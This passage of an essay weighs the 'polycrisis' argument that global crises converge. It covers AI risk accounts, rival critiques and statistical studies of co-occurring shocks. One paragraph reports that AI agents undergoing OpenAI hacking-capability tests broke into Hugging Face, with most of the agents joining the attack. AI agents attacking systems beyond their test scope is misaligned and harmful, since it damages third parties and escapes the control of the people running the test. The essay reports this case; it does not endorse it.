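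Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer and speaker associated with the Consilience Project, calls the shared cause of the separate crises the *metacrisis*. He argues that win-lose competition becomes self-destructive when technology keeps multiplying the competitors' power. If one side gains an advantage from a harmful method, the others must copy it, and eventually the methods are powerful enough to ruin everyone. He sees the world drifting towards either catastrophe or an order oppressive enough to prevent it, and looks for a "third attractor" that avoids both. He takes the danger in Bostrom's remedies more seriously than Bostrom does in his paper, but he explains what the third attractor must avoid much more clearly than which institutions would create it.

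### AI harms that accumulate

A black ball or a lost race would end in a single catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this kind of danger "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller harms from AI build up and interact. These harms would weaken economies and governments at the same time, until almost any further shock could cause a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

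Her illustrative scenario is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and faked videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise design dangerous pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. She calls this a "perfect storm", an image Homer-Dixon and Rockström reject, but she uses it to mean that the harms amplify one another. In one feedback loop, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy.

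Kasirzadeh's account connects the concerns of two groups of researchers who often regard each other as a distraction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has described his fears of extinction as different in kind from the ethical concerns of researchers such as Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If Kasirzadeh is right, enough of the harms that concern Gebru could add up to the disaster Hinton fears. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to criticise a model of how humanity might survive advanced AI for leaving out some of the ways AI could destroy humanity.

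The weakest step is the last one, from severe damage to damage beyond repair. Countries have recovered from world wars and famines. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and leaves open where the critical threshold lies. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, but scientists can measure atmospheric carbon dioxide to within a fraction of a percent, and nobody has a comparable measure of a society's resilience. Without one, it will be hard to distinguish a society that is approaching collapse from one in temporary decline.

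Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedbacks in the scenario make things worse. People who lost their jobs or their privacy would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and some of this would slow the process down. The surveillance loop partly meets this objection, since its citizens do resist. But their resistance only provokes more control, whereas in history many protests have won concessions.

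### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the argument that does not depend on a collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, strikes and choices about what to buy, but mostly because these systems have always needed people. Firms need workers, and about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labour for most of the past century, although the share has slipped since about 2000. States need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to pay or to shoot. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limits the damage they can do.

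If AI can do the work more cheaply, that need disappears. A company that insists on human judgement loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. These are the same incentives as in the first payoff table, and they can operate even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does exactly what its owner asks. People might remain comfortable while losing their influence, which Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

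Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state. Citizens would depend on state payments and have little leverage over a government that no longer needed their taxes. As evidence, they cite *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less answerable to their people. Each attempt to protect people through one system makes them more dependent on another, and companies can use their new wealth to influence politics and culture.

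The comparison with oil states offers some support but does not settle the question, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people in rich democracies contribute little labour and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that pensioners live in societies that still need younger workers and soldiers, and that no country has yet tried democracy without that need. That is true, but it also means that nobody has observed the situation their central claim describes.

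Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and his co-authors assume AI will be rolled out in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate it very differently. A country with strong labour protection might cope with the disruption much better than one without. Kulveit and his co-authors would expect competition between states to reduce these differences, so the objection holds only if cautious countries can fall somewhat behind without serious harm.

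A second argument is that people would revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and Jedlička notes that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-run surveillance and policing to make revolt much harder. The outcome may depend on timing, because workers have far more power if they organise while governments still rely on human police. Resistance can still fail, and the early machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička also worries that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

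*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two accounts into one category, gradual loss of control, and concludes that much of its management would come late in the process, through how societies adopt AI and whether they meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and his co-authors want governments to start measuring earlier by tracking, for instance, the share of output that goes to AI and the share of major business decisions that AI systems make. Wages would be a poor warning sign because, in the simplified economic model they present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do them all.

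## Three ways of denying the convergence

People reject the convergence argument for reasons that contradict one another. Historians and economists near the political centre tend to think that nothing new is happening. Critics on the left agree that the crises are grave but trace them all to capitalism. Some researchers who study threats to humanity's survival think that one danger, usually AI, outweighs the others, and that the others matter mainly because they make it more likely.

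### Nothing new is happening

On a Davos panel in January 2023, Ferguson described the supposed polycrisis as "just history happening". According to a news report reprinted by the speakers' agency WWSG, he listed a financial crisis in 2008 and 2009, a populist and protectionist backlash from 2016, a new cold war between the United States and China from about 2018, a pandemic and a war in eastern Europe. He said it would be surprising if all that had left the world economy unchanged. His list already includes a causal link, since a backlash is a reaction to something, so Ferguson denies only that it is unusual for crises to cause other crises.

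He also doubted one of the trends. World trade had slipped a little relative to output since the financial crisis, which others took as the start of deglobalisation. Ferguson put much of the decline down to commodity prices, which peaked in 2010 and 2011, and pointed out that trade in services was still growing. At Davos in January 2026 he said that he doesn't think history has cycles, because reality is too chaotic (World Economic Forum, *If this is a 'rupture' can the past help us see what comes next?*, 2026). That view conflicts with Turchin's recurring periods of breakdown as well as with Homer-Dixon's argument.

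The Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth argued in 2023 that crises had intersected before and that the world didn't need a new word for it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?*, lists the troubles of the early 2020s: a large land war in Europe, a pandemic, refugees, inflation, weak global institutions and democracies turning inward. He points out that the same list describes the early 1920s. Troop movements and wartime censorship had helped influenza spread, and the war and the pandemic together weakened the postwar order.

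This precedent shows that linked crises are not new, but that is little comfort. Drezner himself says that the world turned much darker a decade later, so anyone who warned in 1923 that the troubles might combine into a catastrophe would have been right. The 1970s ended better. Past linked crises therefore suggest a wide range of outcomes, and we can't tell which to expect just from knowing that such crises have happened before.

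In Vox's *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, Homer-Dixon replies to Ferguson that humanity's situation is new. People use six times as much energy as in 1950, and since then they have consumed about 60 percent of all the energy humanity has ever produced. The world's population has grown from 2 billion in 1925 to more than 8 billion. Cholera took years to travel round the world in the nineteenth century and influenza took months in 1918, but a new virus now takes only weeks. He grants that only one of the four changes he describes, the Earth's growing heat imbalance, is plainly bad for people.

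But new conditions need not produce worse disasters. Covid spread faster than the 1918 influenza but killed a much smaller share of humanity, by most estimates around 0.3 percent compared with 2 or 3 percent. This was partly because a richer and better-connected world developed vaccines within a year. Homer-Dixon has shown that the present is unlike the past, which is enough to answer Kluth. To answer Ferguson, he would also have to show that the differences make crises spread further or do more harm. Researchers have tried to settle part of this question by counting how often shocks have coincided in the same country, including since 2000.

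### Imaginary links and helpful ones

The economist Noah Smith, writing on his blog Noahpinion in 2022, thinks two habits of mind make the links look stronger than they are. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and news outlets constantly report bad events. People also tend to see patterns in unconnected events.

Smith illustrates this with a diagram in which Tooze drew arrows between the risks of 2022. One arrow ran from China to the boycott of Russian gas, which China had not joined. Another linked American party politics to military aid for Ukraine, although both parties supported the aid. A third ran from high oil prices to the climate crisis, which high oil prices help to ease. Smith's point about the aid became weaker from late 2023, when Republicans in the House of Representatives held up a large aid package for about half a year. A link that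 looks fanciful one year can be real the next, so neither Tooze's diagram nor Smith's criticism of it is a substitute for evidence.

Smith argues that if crises are only weakly linked, they behave like unrelated investments, so while one gets worse another is probably improving. He also thinks many mechanisms push back against shocks. High prices correct shortages, voters punish politicians who overreach, and central banks raise interest rates when inflation rises.

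Some of these responses ease problems other than the one that prompted them, which Smith calls a *polysolution*. The New Deal responded to the Depression but also gave the United States a lasting system of social insurance. After Russia cut gas deliveries, the European Commission proposed that renewables should supply 45 percent of the EU's energy by 2030, up from its earlier proposal of 40 percent. Solar panels and batteries get cheaper as companies build more of them, so Smith expected Europe's rush to help China and India cut their emissions too. In 2023 the EU settled on a binding 42.5 percent, above the Commission's first proposal but below the one Smith cited. The historian Harold James (2024) makes the same case over a longer period, arguing that such crises have tended to produce innovations that left people richer and safer.

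Drezner adds two cases from 2022 in which one crisis relieved another. China's lockdowns damaged its own economy, but they also reduced its demand for oil and other goods just as inflation was rising elsewhere. Europe got through its first winter with little Russian gas partly because the weather was mild, and Drezner thinks climate change probably contributed to that. But the heat of 2022 hurt India's wheat growers.

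Writers on the polycrisis say that the world's systems are so complex that nobody can predict how a shock will travel through them. Drezner's most searching objection is to ask how, in that case, they know that the effects will mostly be harmful. The Cascade researchers had written only that worsening "seems more likely". A better reason to expect harm is that people have adjusted supply chains, hospitals and banks over many years to work under normal conditions, and an accidental change to something well adjusted usually makes it worse, as a random change to a car engine would.

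That reason applies to the immediate effects of a shock, but not to people's responses, which aren't random. So the disagreement is about whether deliberate responses are quick and good enough to outweigh the first damage. Smith is confident that they are, because he thinks people cooperate most in an emergency. Archaeologists have found some support for a related idea in prehistoric populations that withstood later shocks better after frequent earlier ones. But the buffers work best for those who can afford them, and a response that protects one country can hurt another. Smith concedes that when rich countries raise interest rates, money leaves poorer ones, their currencies fall, and their food and fuel cost more.

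Drezner's remaining complaint is about the idea's effect, not its truth. He thinks charts in which everything causes everything else encourage the fatalism that the economist Albert Hirschman called the "futility thesis", the belief that it is too late to act. Homer-Dixon does at least propose making travel restrictions a regular response to new viruses and using taxes and regulation to get companies to diversify their crops, software and financial products.

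### AI at the speed of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly sceptical about AI, the fastest-moving trend on the lists. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of life. They distinguish inventing a method from making products, first using those products, and reorganising work around them. The last stage can be much slower than the first. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines to suit them, which took about forty years.

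Narayanan and Kapoor think the delay is longer in risky work because mistakes there can do serious harm. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, which gives regulators, courts and professional bodies time to adapt.

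They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. Uber abandoned its self-driving cars after one killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors' Cruise lost its permit in California after an accident in 2023, while the more careful Waymo kept expanding. This fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, because the companies that cut corners lost. But those crashes happened on public streets, with police and journalists present, and a laboratory whose accidents nobody else saw would not face the same pressure.

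Their later writing makes clearer what would change their minds. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who take seriously the possibility of superhuman AI within years, the two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that it would not be one if companies built and deployed such a system in the near future. They still disagree partly about when such a system might arrive and partly about whether a very capable system would spread slowly anyway.

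The economic figures for 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor:

- The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. This is quick for a business technology, but it leaves nearly four firms in five without it.
- McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps. That was up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.
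- Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

AI companies are an exception. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and writing code is only part of research. Even so, the company reorganised a large part of its work in about fifteen months rather than forty years.

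Some harms also occur before a product is released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were taking a test, so the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and insurers gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for jobs, schools and most of the economy, where harm depends on many people using a technology, but weaker for engineered viruses, cyberattacks and laboratory accidents, where a few users can cause harm.

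### One cause beneath them all

Critics on the left accept that things are going badly wrong but object to what the word "polycrisis" leaves out. In the essay *Whose Polycrisis?*, Sial (2023), a development researcher at the University of Manchester, complains that the usual accounts treat the pandemic, climate disasters, the war in Ukraine and rising prices as crises with separate origins that happen to affect one another. She warns that the idea will become one more neoliberal buzzword unless the people who use it seriously question who holds power and find ways to challenge them.

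*Polycrisis and global inequality* (2025) builds on Sial and argues that writers in rich countries understate how unevenly crises fall. In the 1980s, many poor countries went through debt crises, droughts and collapsing public services all at once, and few people in Europe thought this needed a new word. Ferguson similarly claims that such things are nothing new, but he concludes that the alarm is overdone, while these critics conclude that it should have come forty years ago.

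The economist Thomas Palley sets out the alternative most systematically in *Capitalism and the polycrisis* (2026), which identifies six crises: economic instability and stagnation, inequality, AI and robotics, a drift towards "proto-fascism", American militarism with its danger of nuclear war, and ecological catastrophe. He contrasts two explanations for them. In the bad-apples picture, which he attributes to liberals including Tooze, each crisis has its own cause, although one may make another worse. In the bad-barrel picture, which he holds, capitalism causes all six.

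The choice matters because the explanations call for different remedies. If capitalism is the common cause of the crises, a grain reserve or a banking rule deals with only one of its effects, and others will follow. In an article at PPESydney, the political economist Andreas Bieler similarly argues that Tooze's method of counting "radical challenges" and mapping their connections can't distinguish a structural crisis from its symptoms. Bieler builds his own approach around that distinction in *Dissecting the Polycrisis, Charting the Conceptual Terrain of Enquiry* (2026). Strategy of Refusal's *The Mirage of Polycrisis* also argues that Tooze sees the world from the position of the state and so ends up with a programme of stabilising things as they are. Tooze's picture of politics as an endless tightrope walk does come close to that.

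One plausible common cause is the pursuit of profit. Companies raise profits by holding down wages, replacing workers with machines and dumping waste, including carbon dioxide, where it costs them nothing. Their owners spend some of the profits on influencing governments, which then fail to pass the taxes and rules that would have corrected these problems. On this account, one incentive leads to inequality, automation, warming and distrust of politics. War and pandemics are harder to explain this way, since both are far older than capitalism.

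Two facts suggest that capitalism isn't the whole explanation. First, the Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry and still drained most of the Aral Sea, built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and used more energy per unit of output than Western countries did. Marxists can answer that it had to compete with capitalist rivals, which partly explains the warheads but explains little about the Aral Sea. Second, western Europe and North America were also capitalist in the 1950s and 1960s, when wages there rose quickly and inequality was low, so capitalism alone can't explain why other periods were worse.

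Palley answers the problem of timing by arguing that the neoliberal era, from 1980, brought the polycrisis to the surface. This explanation fits American inequality well but global inequality less well, because inequality between countries has narrowed. It also shifts the blame from capitalism itself to one way of running it, and many social democrats would say the remedy is to run it differently.

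A common cause does not rule out interaction either. Palley accepts that AI could widen inequality and that inequality could strengthen the far right, which are the kinds of links Homer-Dixon's group draws. If both causes operate, a government that stopped the common one would still have to deal with export bans and bank runs already under way. The single-cause critics have a stronger case in Sial's narrower claim that power decides who suffers most in a crisis and which remedies are considered. In 2021, rich countries bought far more vaccine than they needed while most Africans waited for a first dose. A map of linked risks that left out who could pay would not explain that difference.

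### One danger outweighs the rest

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an *existential catastrophe*, one that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years. The largest part, about one in ten, comes from AI that does not share human values, followed by engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. He gives nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each. These are his considered guesses. If they are even roughly right, giving equal attention to every entry on a list of global risks would be a serious mistake.

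Ord treats some of the other trends as *risk factors*, a term he defines exactly. Something that can vary, such as hostility between great powers, is a risk factor if an existential catastrophe is more likely when that thing is at its highest achievable level than when it is at its lowest. The amount it adds to the risk today is the chance of catastrophe at its present level minus the chance at its lowest achievable level.

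Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent now, but would be 4 percent if the great powers trusted one another as much as they realistically could and 9 percent if they were close to war. Hostility then contributes 2 percentage points, and could add 3 more if it got worse. By this measure, reducing hostility to its lowest realistic level would do twice as much good as eliminating a separate danger with a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. Ord guesses that roughly a tenth of this century's total risk would disappear if people could be sure the great powers would not go to war with one another. On his figures that is more than 1.5 percentage points, several times the direct risk from nuclear war and climate change together.

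The calculation changes when two factors act at once. The table gives hypothetical probabilities of an AI catastrophe for different combinations of rivalry between states and distrust within them.

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild rivalry** | 4% | 5% |
| **Intense rivalry** | 5% | 10% |

If the world is now in the bottom right-hand corner, where rivalry and distrust are both high, easing rivalry alone would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, so rivalry contributes 5 points. By the same reasoning, distrust also contributes 5 points. But easing both would cut the risk by 6 points, not 10. Each factor alone adds 1 point to the 4 percent baseline, and the other 4 points arise only when the two occur together.

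So Ord's definition can express the convergence writers' claim that a trend does more harm when other harmful trends are present. Both approaches allow for trends interacting, but they conflict over which disasters count and which trends matter. The table is hard to fill in because no AI catastrophe has happened. Nobody can observe how often one follows from each combination, so every number has to come from judgement or a model.

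Another objection is moral. A decade of famine, or a war that killed 100 million people, barely counts in Ord's measure unless it also made humanity's permanent ruin more likely. Someone who cares about those deaths for their own sake can accept all his probabilities and still want to spend far more on preventing debt crises, food shortages and ordinary wars than his ranking implies.

### A century of change in a decade

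The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse offer a different reason to put AI first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less.

They note that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the total intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast, because companies keep adding computer chips and getting more from each one. AI does only a small share of all research at first, so its faster growth barely affects the total. Once AI's contribution rivals that of people, the growth of total research effort speeds up sharply.

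At 4 percent a year, research effort takes a century to grow fiftyfold. If it grew 25-fold a year, or roughly 500 times faster, that would take about fifteen months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be slower than that, because scientists must still run experiments, build factories and wait for crops to grow or patients to recover.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the hundred years from 1925 squeezed into ten. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would become about eight months, and people would first walk on the moon in 1929. Presidents and parliaments would think no faster, but they would have about thirty-one hours instead of thirteen days to handle the Cuban missile crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several "grand challenges" to arrive close together, among them new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships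 that AI makes hard to overthrow, races to claim resources in space, and the question of whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. They think people can't safely leave all of these for later AI systems to solve, because some decisions would come before such systems were ready or trustworthy.

The step from more thinking to more technology is a weak one in the argument. The 2026 research on coding is a small-scale warning, since a 180 percent rise in activity produced a much smaller rise in finished software. If experiments, permits and construction hold research back, adding a million AI researchers may mostly mean longer waits for laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that clever researchers need fewer experiments and can design better laboratories, and that even a threefold acceleration would put thirty years of change into ten. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people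 still have to adopt whatever the machines invent. Slow adoption delays the benefits more than the dangers, since an army can use a new weapon long before hospitals have learned to use a new medicine.

This argument puts one danger first, but it still implies a kind of convergence. Several threats arrive in the same decade because a single cause speeds them all up, and some would also worsen one another, for example if a dictatorship acquired the new weapons. Debt, ageing and inequality are not essential to this convergence, though, because a prosperous, equal and well-governed world would face the same rush of threats.

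### What each denial rejects

Ferguson, Kluth and Drezner can accept that several trends are worsening at once, but they dispute that the trends now affect one another in a way that is new or mostly harmful. Smith agrees with them and also denies that the trends weaken people's ability to respond together, because he thinks danger strengthens it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the ten-year horizon, at least for AI.

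Sial and Palley accept that the trends are worsening and are, if anything, gloomier about the outcome. They object to explaining the crises by the links between them, because they think the crises share a cause. Palley's disagreement is partly about emphasis, since he grants that the links exist.

Ord, MacAskill and Moorhouse do not need the premise that crises eventually sustain one another, because a single technology could destroy civilisation without any chain of crises. They keep the premise about weakened cooperation, which is why they care about great-power rivalry. If AI develops as quickly as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, all three can also defend the ten-year horizon more easily than anyone whose argument relies on debt or a warming climate.

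## Do shocks occur together more often than chance predicts?

Homer-Dixon and Rockström called the likelihood of coincidence "vanishingly small" without saying how many crises would overlap by chance. Some will overlap even if they are unconnected, so the first step is to estimate how many.

### What unrelated crises would do

Suppose a country could have a bank collapse, an epidemic, a war or a famine, each with a 5 percent chance of happening in any decade. Suppose also that these crises are independent, so one happening doesn't change the chance of the others. The chance of avoiding all four in a decade is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81.5 percent, so at least one happens in 18.5 percent of decades. Two or more happen in 1.4 percent of decades.

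By chance alone, a country would suffer a double crisis in about one decade in seventy. Among 175 countries with the same odds, two or three would suffer one in any given decade, and most news coverage would be about those countries.

Now suppose that one decade in five is stressed, perhaps because interest rates are high worldwide. Each crisis has a 21 percent chance in a stressed decade and a 1 percent chance in a calm one. The average is still 5 percent, but two or more crises occur in 4.0 percent of decades, nearly three times as often as before. At least one crisis occurs in only 15.4 percent of decades. The shared cause leaves the long-run number of crises unchanged but concentrates them in fewer decades.

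Suppose instead that one crisis can cause another. The risk is again the same in every decade, with each of the four crises having a 5 percent chance of starting on its own. Each crisis that does so also has a 10 percent chance of setting off each of the other three. At least one crisis still occurs in 18.5 percent of decades, because a crisis has to occur before it can set off others. Two or more occur in 6.0 percent, and this time the total number of crises also rises.

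| | Independent | Shared cause | One sets off another |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one crisis in a decade | 18.5% | 15.4% | 18.5% |
| Two or more | 1.4% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Crises per 100 decades | 20 | 20 | 26, if chains stop after one step |

An excess of double crises could come from a shared cause or from crises triggering one another. A researcher can start to tell which if she knows what the shared cause might be. In the shared-cause example, crises are independent within stressed decades. Two or more occur in 19.6 percent of those decades, as expected from four independent 21 percent chances. If crises trigger one another, the excess remains however she sorts the decades.

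If each crisis became twice as likely but the crises stayed independent of each other, the share of decades with two crises would rise almost fourfold, from 1.4 to 5.2 percent. A rise in coincidences may therefore mean only that there are more shocks, or that people record more of them.

### Fifty years of shocks in 175 countries

In *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025) counted shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They defined a shock as a sudden event with noticeable effects, which includes both triggers and crises, and left slow stresses for later work. They merged existing databases and sorted the events into six kinds.

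| Kind of shock | What it includes | Number worldwide, 1970–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Climatic | Droughts, floods, storms, wildfires, extreme temperatures | Rose until the early 2000s, then levelled off at about 300 a year |
| Geophysical | Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions | Rose from 1975 to 2000, then levelled off |
| Ecological | Failures of food production, outbreaks of disease | Rose unevenly to almost 160 in 2009 |
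| Economic | Banking, currency and government debt crises | Peaked at over 100 a year between 1987 and 1999 |
| Technological | Transport accidents, explosions, chemical spills | About 25 a year in the 1970s, 300 in the early 2000s and 200 in the 2010s |
| Conflict | Terrorist attacks, wars within and between states | Fell from 1995 to 2005, rose steeply, then fell again after 2010 |

To measure co-occurrence, Delannoy and his co-authors listed the types of shock that struck each country in each year and counted every pair. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and an epidemic in 1991 adds three pairs to that year's total. They then divided the total by the number of pairs there would be if every country suffered every type of shock every year.

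Climatic, technological and conflict shocks were the categories that most often occurred together. Among individual types of shock, the three most common pairs were terrorist attacks with civil conflicts, terrorist attacks with floods, and terrorist attacks with currency crises. Excluding terrorism, the most common pairs were floods with currency crises, civil conflicts with currency crises, and floods with storms.

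These rankings don't show which shocks occur together more often than chance predicts, because a common shock will often coincide with others by chance. If floods hit a country in half of all years and currency crises in 8 percent, the two will coincide in 4 percent of years even if they are unrelated. If wars and debt crises each occur in 5 percent of years and coincide in 2 percent, they coincide half as often as floods and currency crises, but eight times as often as chance predicts. Delannoy and colleagues report how often shocks coincide but do not compare those figures with chance.

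Co-occurrence rose in every region from 1970 to about 2000. It rose fastest in Asia (here excluding Japan, the Middle East and the former Soviet states), where it reached close to 1.75 percent of the maximum. Other regions peaked at between 0.5 and 1 percent. These shares are small because the maximum is very high. The 36 types of shock in the paper's list can form 630 pairs, so 1.75 percent is about 11 pairs per country per year if the maximum is calculated separately for each region. That is roughly what a country experiences when it suffers five types of shock in a year, which form ten pairs.

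In a note for a seminar, Delannoy writes that co-occurrence kept rising in Asia after 2000 while it levelled off or declined in other regions. The paper instead reports that it fell steadily in every region except the Middle East and Africa, where it stagnated, and the abstract describes it as "plateauing or declining in all regions". Asia still had the highest level after 2000, but its steep rise came earlier.

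A second discrepancy is harder to explain. *The dynamics of polycrisis*, a summary from the lead author's institute, the Stockholm Resilience Centre, reports that up to 75 percent of shocks in Asia co-occur, compared with 25 percent in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. It also calls the clustering of climatic, technological and conflict shocks statistically significant. The text of the paper contains neither percentage and describes no significance test.

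### How far the count can be trusted

The rise before 2000 is the most doubtful result, because record-keeping improved over the same years. Earthquakes are the clearest example. The number of recorded geophysical disasters climbed from 1975 to 2000, though nobody thinks earthquakes became steadily more frequent. Growing cities in earthquake zones can explain some of the increase, but Delannoy and his co-authors acknowledge that early records miss many earthquakes and floods.

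Better reporting greatly increases the number of shocks recorded as occurring together. Suppose two unrelated shocks each strike a country in 20 percent of years, and a database records half of them in 1970 and all of them by 2000. Each shock appears to become twice as common, and the share of years in which both are recorded rises from 1 percent to 4 percent, although the shocks are no more frequent than before.

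Delannoy and colleagues think the curve flattened after 2000 because reporting became more systematic. If they are right, co-occurrence stopped rising in the years with the most reliable records, which counts against the view that crises have become more entangled this century. However, the data on food production end in 2013, so for its last six years the database could not record any pair that included a failed harvest or a collapsed fishery, which would lower the total.

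Counting by country produces more pairs in large countries than in small ones, because shocks that are far apart can still count as a coincidence. A flood in Assam and a terrorist attack in Kashmir, some 2,000 kilometres away, are paired because both are in India. The method also misses effects that cross a border or carry over into a new year. It could not pair Russia's drought and export ban of 2010 with the Tunisian uprising that followed, although this is one of the cases that Homer-Dixon and his co-authors rely on.

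The study also gives every shock the same weight. A flood that killed ten people counts as much as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000. Delannoy and his co-authors had a good reason, since the databases record deaths and losses too inconsistently to compare. But the convergence argument is about how much harm crises do together, and that harm could change a lot while the number of coinciding shocks stays constant. The databases also leave out social unrest, migration, political crises and trade conflicts, which are prominent on most lists of converging trends.

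Delannoy and his co-authors note that two shocks in the same country and year may be unrelated. Their count also ends in 2019, so it leaves out the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

### Tests that allow for chance

Other researchers have studied fewer kinds of event and tested whether they occur together more often than chance predicts. One method is event coincidence analysis, which *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) illustrates with floods and epidemics. Researchers calculate the share of epidemics that came within a set time after a flood, such as two months, and compare it with the share they would expect if both kinds of event occurred at random. They can also vary the delay and reverse the order to see which event tends to come first and by how long.

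*Armed-conflict risks enhanced by climate-related disasters in ethnically fractionalized countries* applied this method to the years from 1980 to 2010. About 9 percent of outbreaks of armed conflict coincided with a disaster such as a heatwave or drought. In countries with deep ethnic divisions, the share was about 23 percent. The study found no sign that disasters directly trigger conflicts, but suggests that they make existing tensions more dangerous.

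A later study led by the political scientist Tobias Ide covered 1980 to 2016. It combined the same method with case studies and a structured comparison of countries, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Risk for armed conflict increases immediately after climate related disasters* (2020). Co-author Carl-Friedrich Schleussner says in the University of Hamburg's *Climate-related disasters increase risks of conflict in vulnerable countries* (2020) that almost a third of conflict outbreaks in vulnerable countries over the previous decade came within seven days of a disaster.

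Some of that overlap could be chance, because some countries have disasters so often that many dates fall within a week after one. EM-DAT, the disaster database that Delannoy and his co-authors used most, lists 20 disasters in Indonesia in 2025 in its yearly summary, *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026). If disasters struck at random at that rate, about 32 percent of all dates would have one in the week before. Most vulnerable countries have fewer disasters than Indonesia, so chance would give them a lower share, and the method is designed to correct for this. Schleussner says the result means that disasters raise the risk of an outbreak, not that they cause conflicts.

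Economic shocks give the clearest evidence of clustering. *Empirical facts characterizing banking crises* (2019) reports strong positive correlations between banking crises in different countries, even ones as far apart as Nicaragua and Egypt. The correlations were about as strong between continents as within them. This suggests a worldwide cause, such as a change in global interest rates, because crises that spread mainly between neighbours should be more strongly correlated within continents. But this isn't proof, since crises could also spread between distant countries through bank lending.

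Vallarino (2026), in *Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America*, went further towards separating the two explanations. He used monthly data from October 2007 to April 2026 on eleven countries' *spreads*, the extra interest investors demand to lend to a government they consider risky. He counted a country as stressed in a month when its spread jumped by much more than usual for that country, so the threshold is higher for volatile Argentina than for steady Chile.

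To estimate how much overlap chance would produce, Vallarino shuffled the timing of each country's months of stress 1,000 times. This kept the number of stressed months in each country but removed any connection between countries. The real months of stress overlapped far more than the shuffled ones, and the probability of that much overlap from independent timing was below one in a thousand. By a rough calculation, if each of the eleven countries were independently stressed in one month out of twenty, five or more would be stressed together about once in 750 years. In March 2020, spreads rose sharply in all eleven at the same time.

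Shuffling alone could not show whether a shared cause explained the clustering, so he then tried to remove the effect of any such cause. Ordinary correlations between countries were higher in the months with the most widespread stress, but the difference disappeared when he measured how closely each pair moved after allowing for the movements of the other countries. He concludes that most of the clustering came from common factors, such as investors everywhere becoming less willing to take risks.

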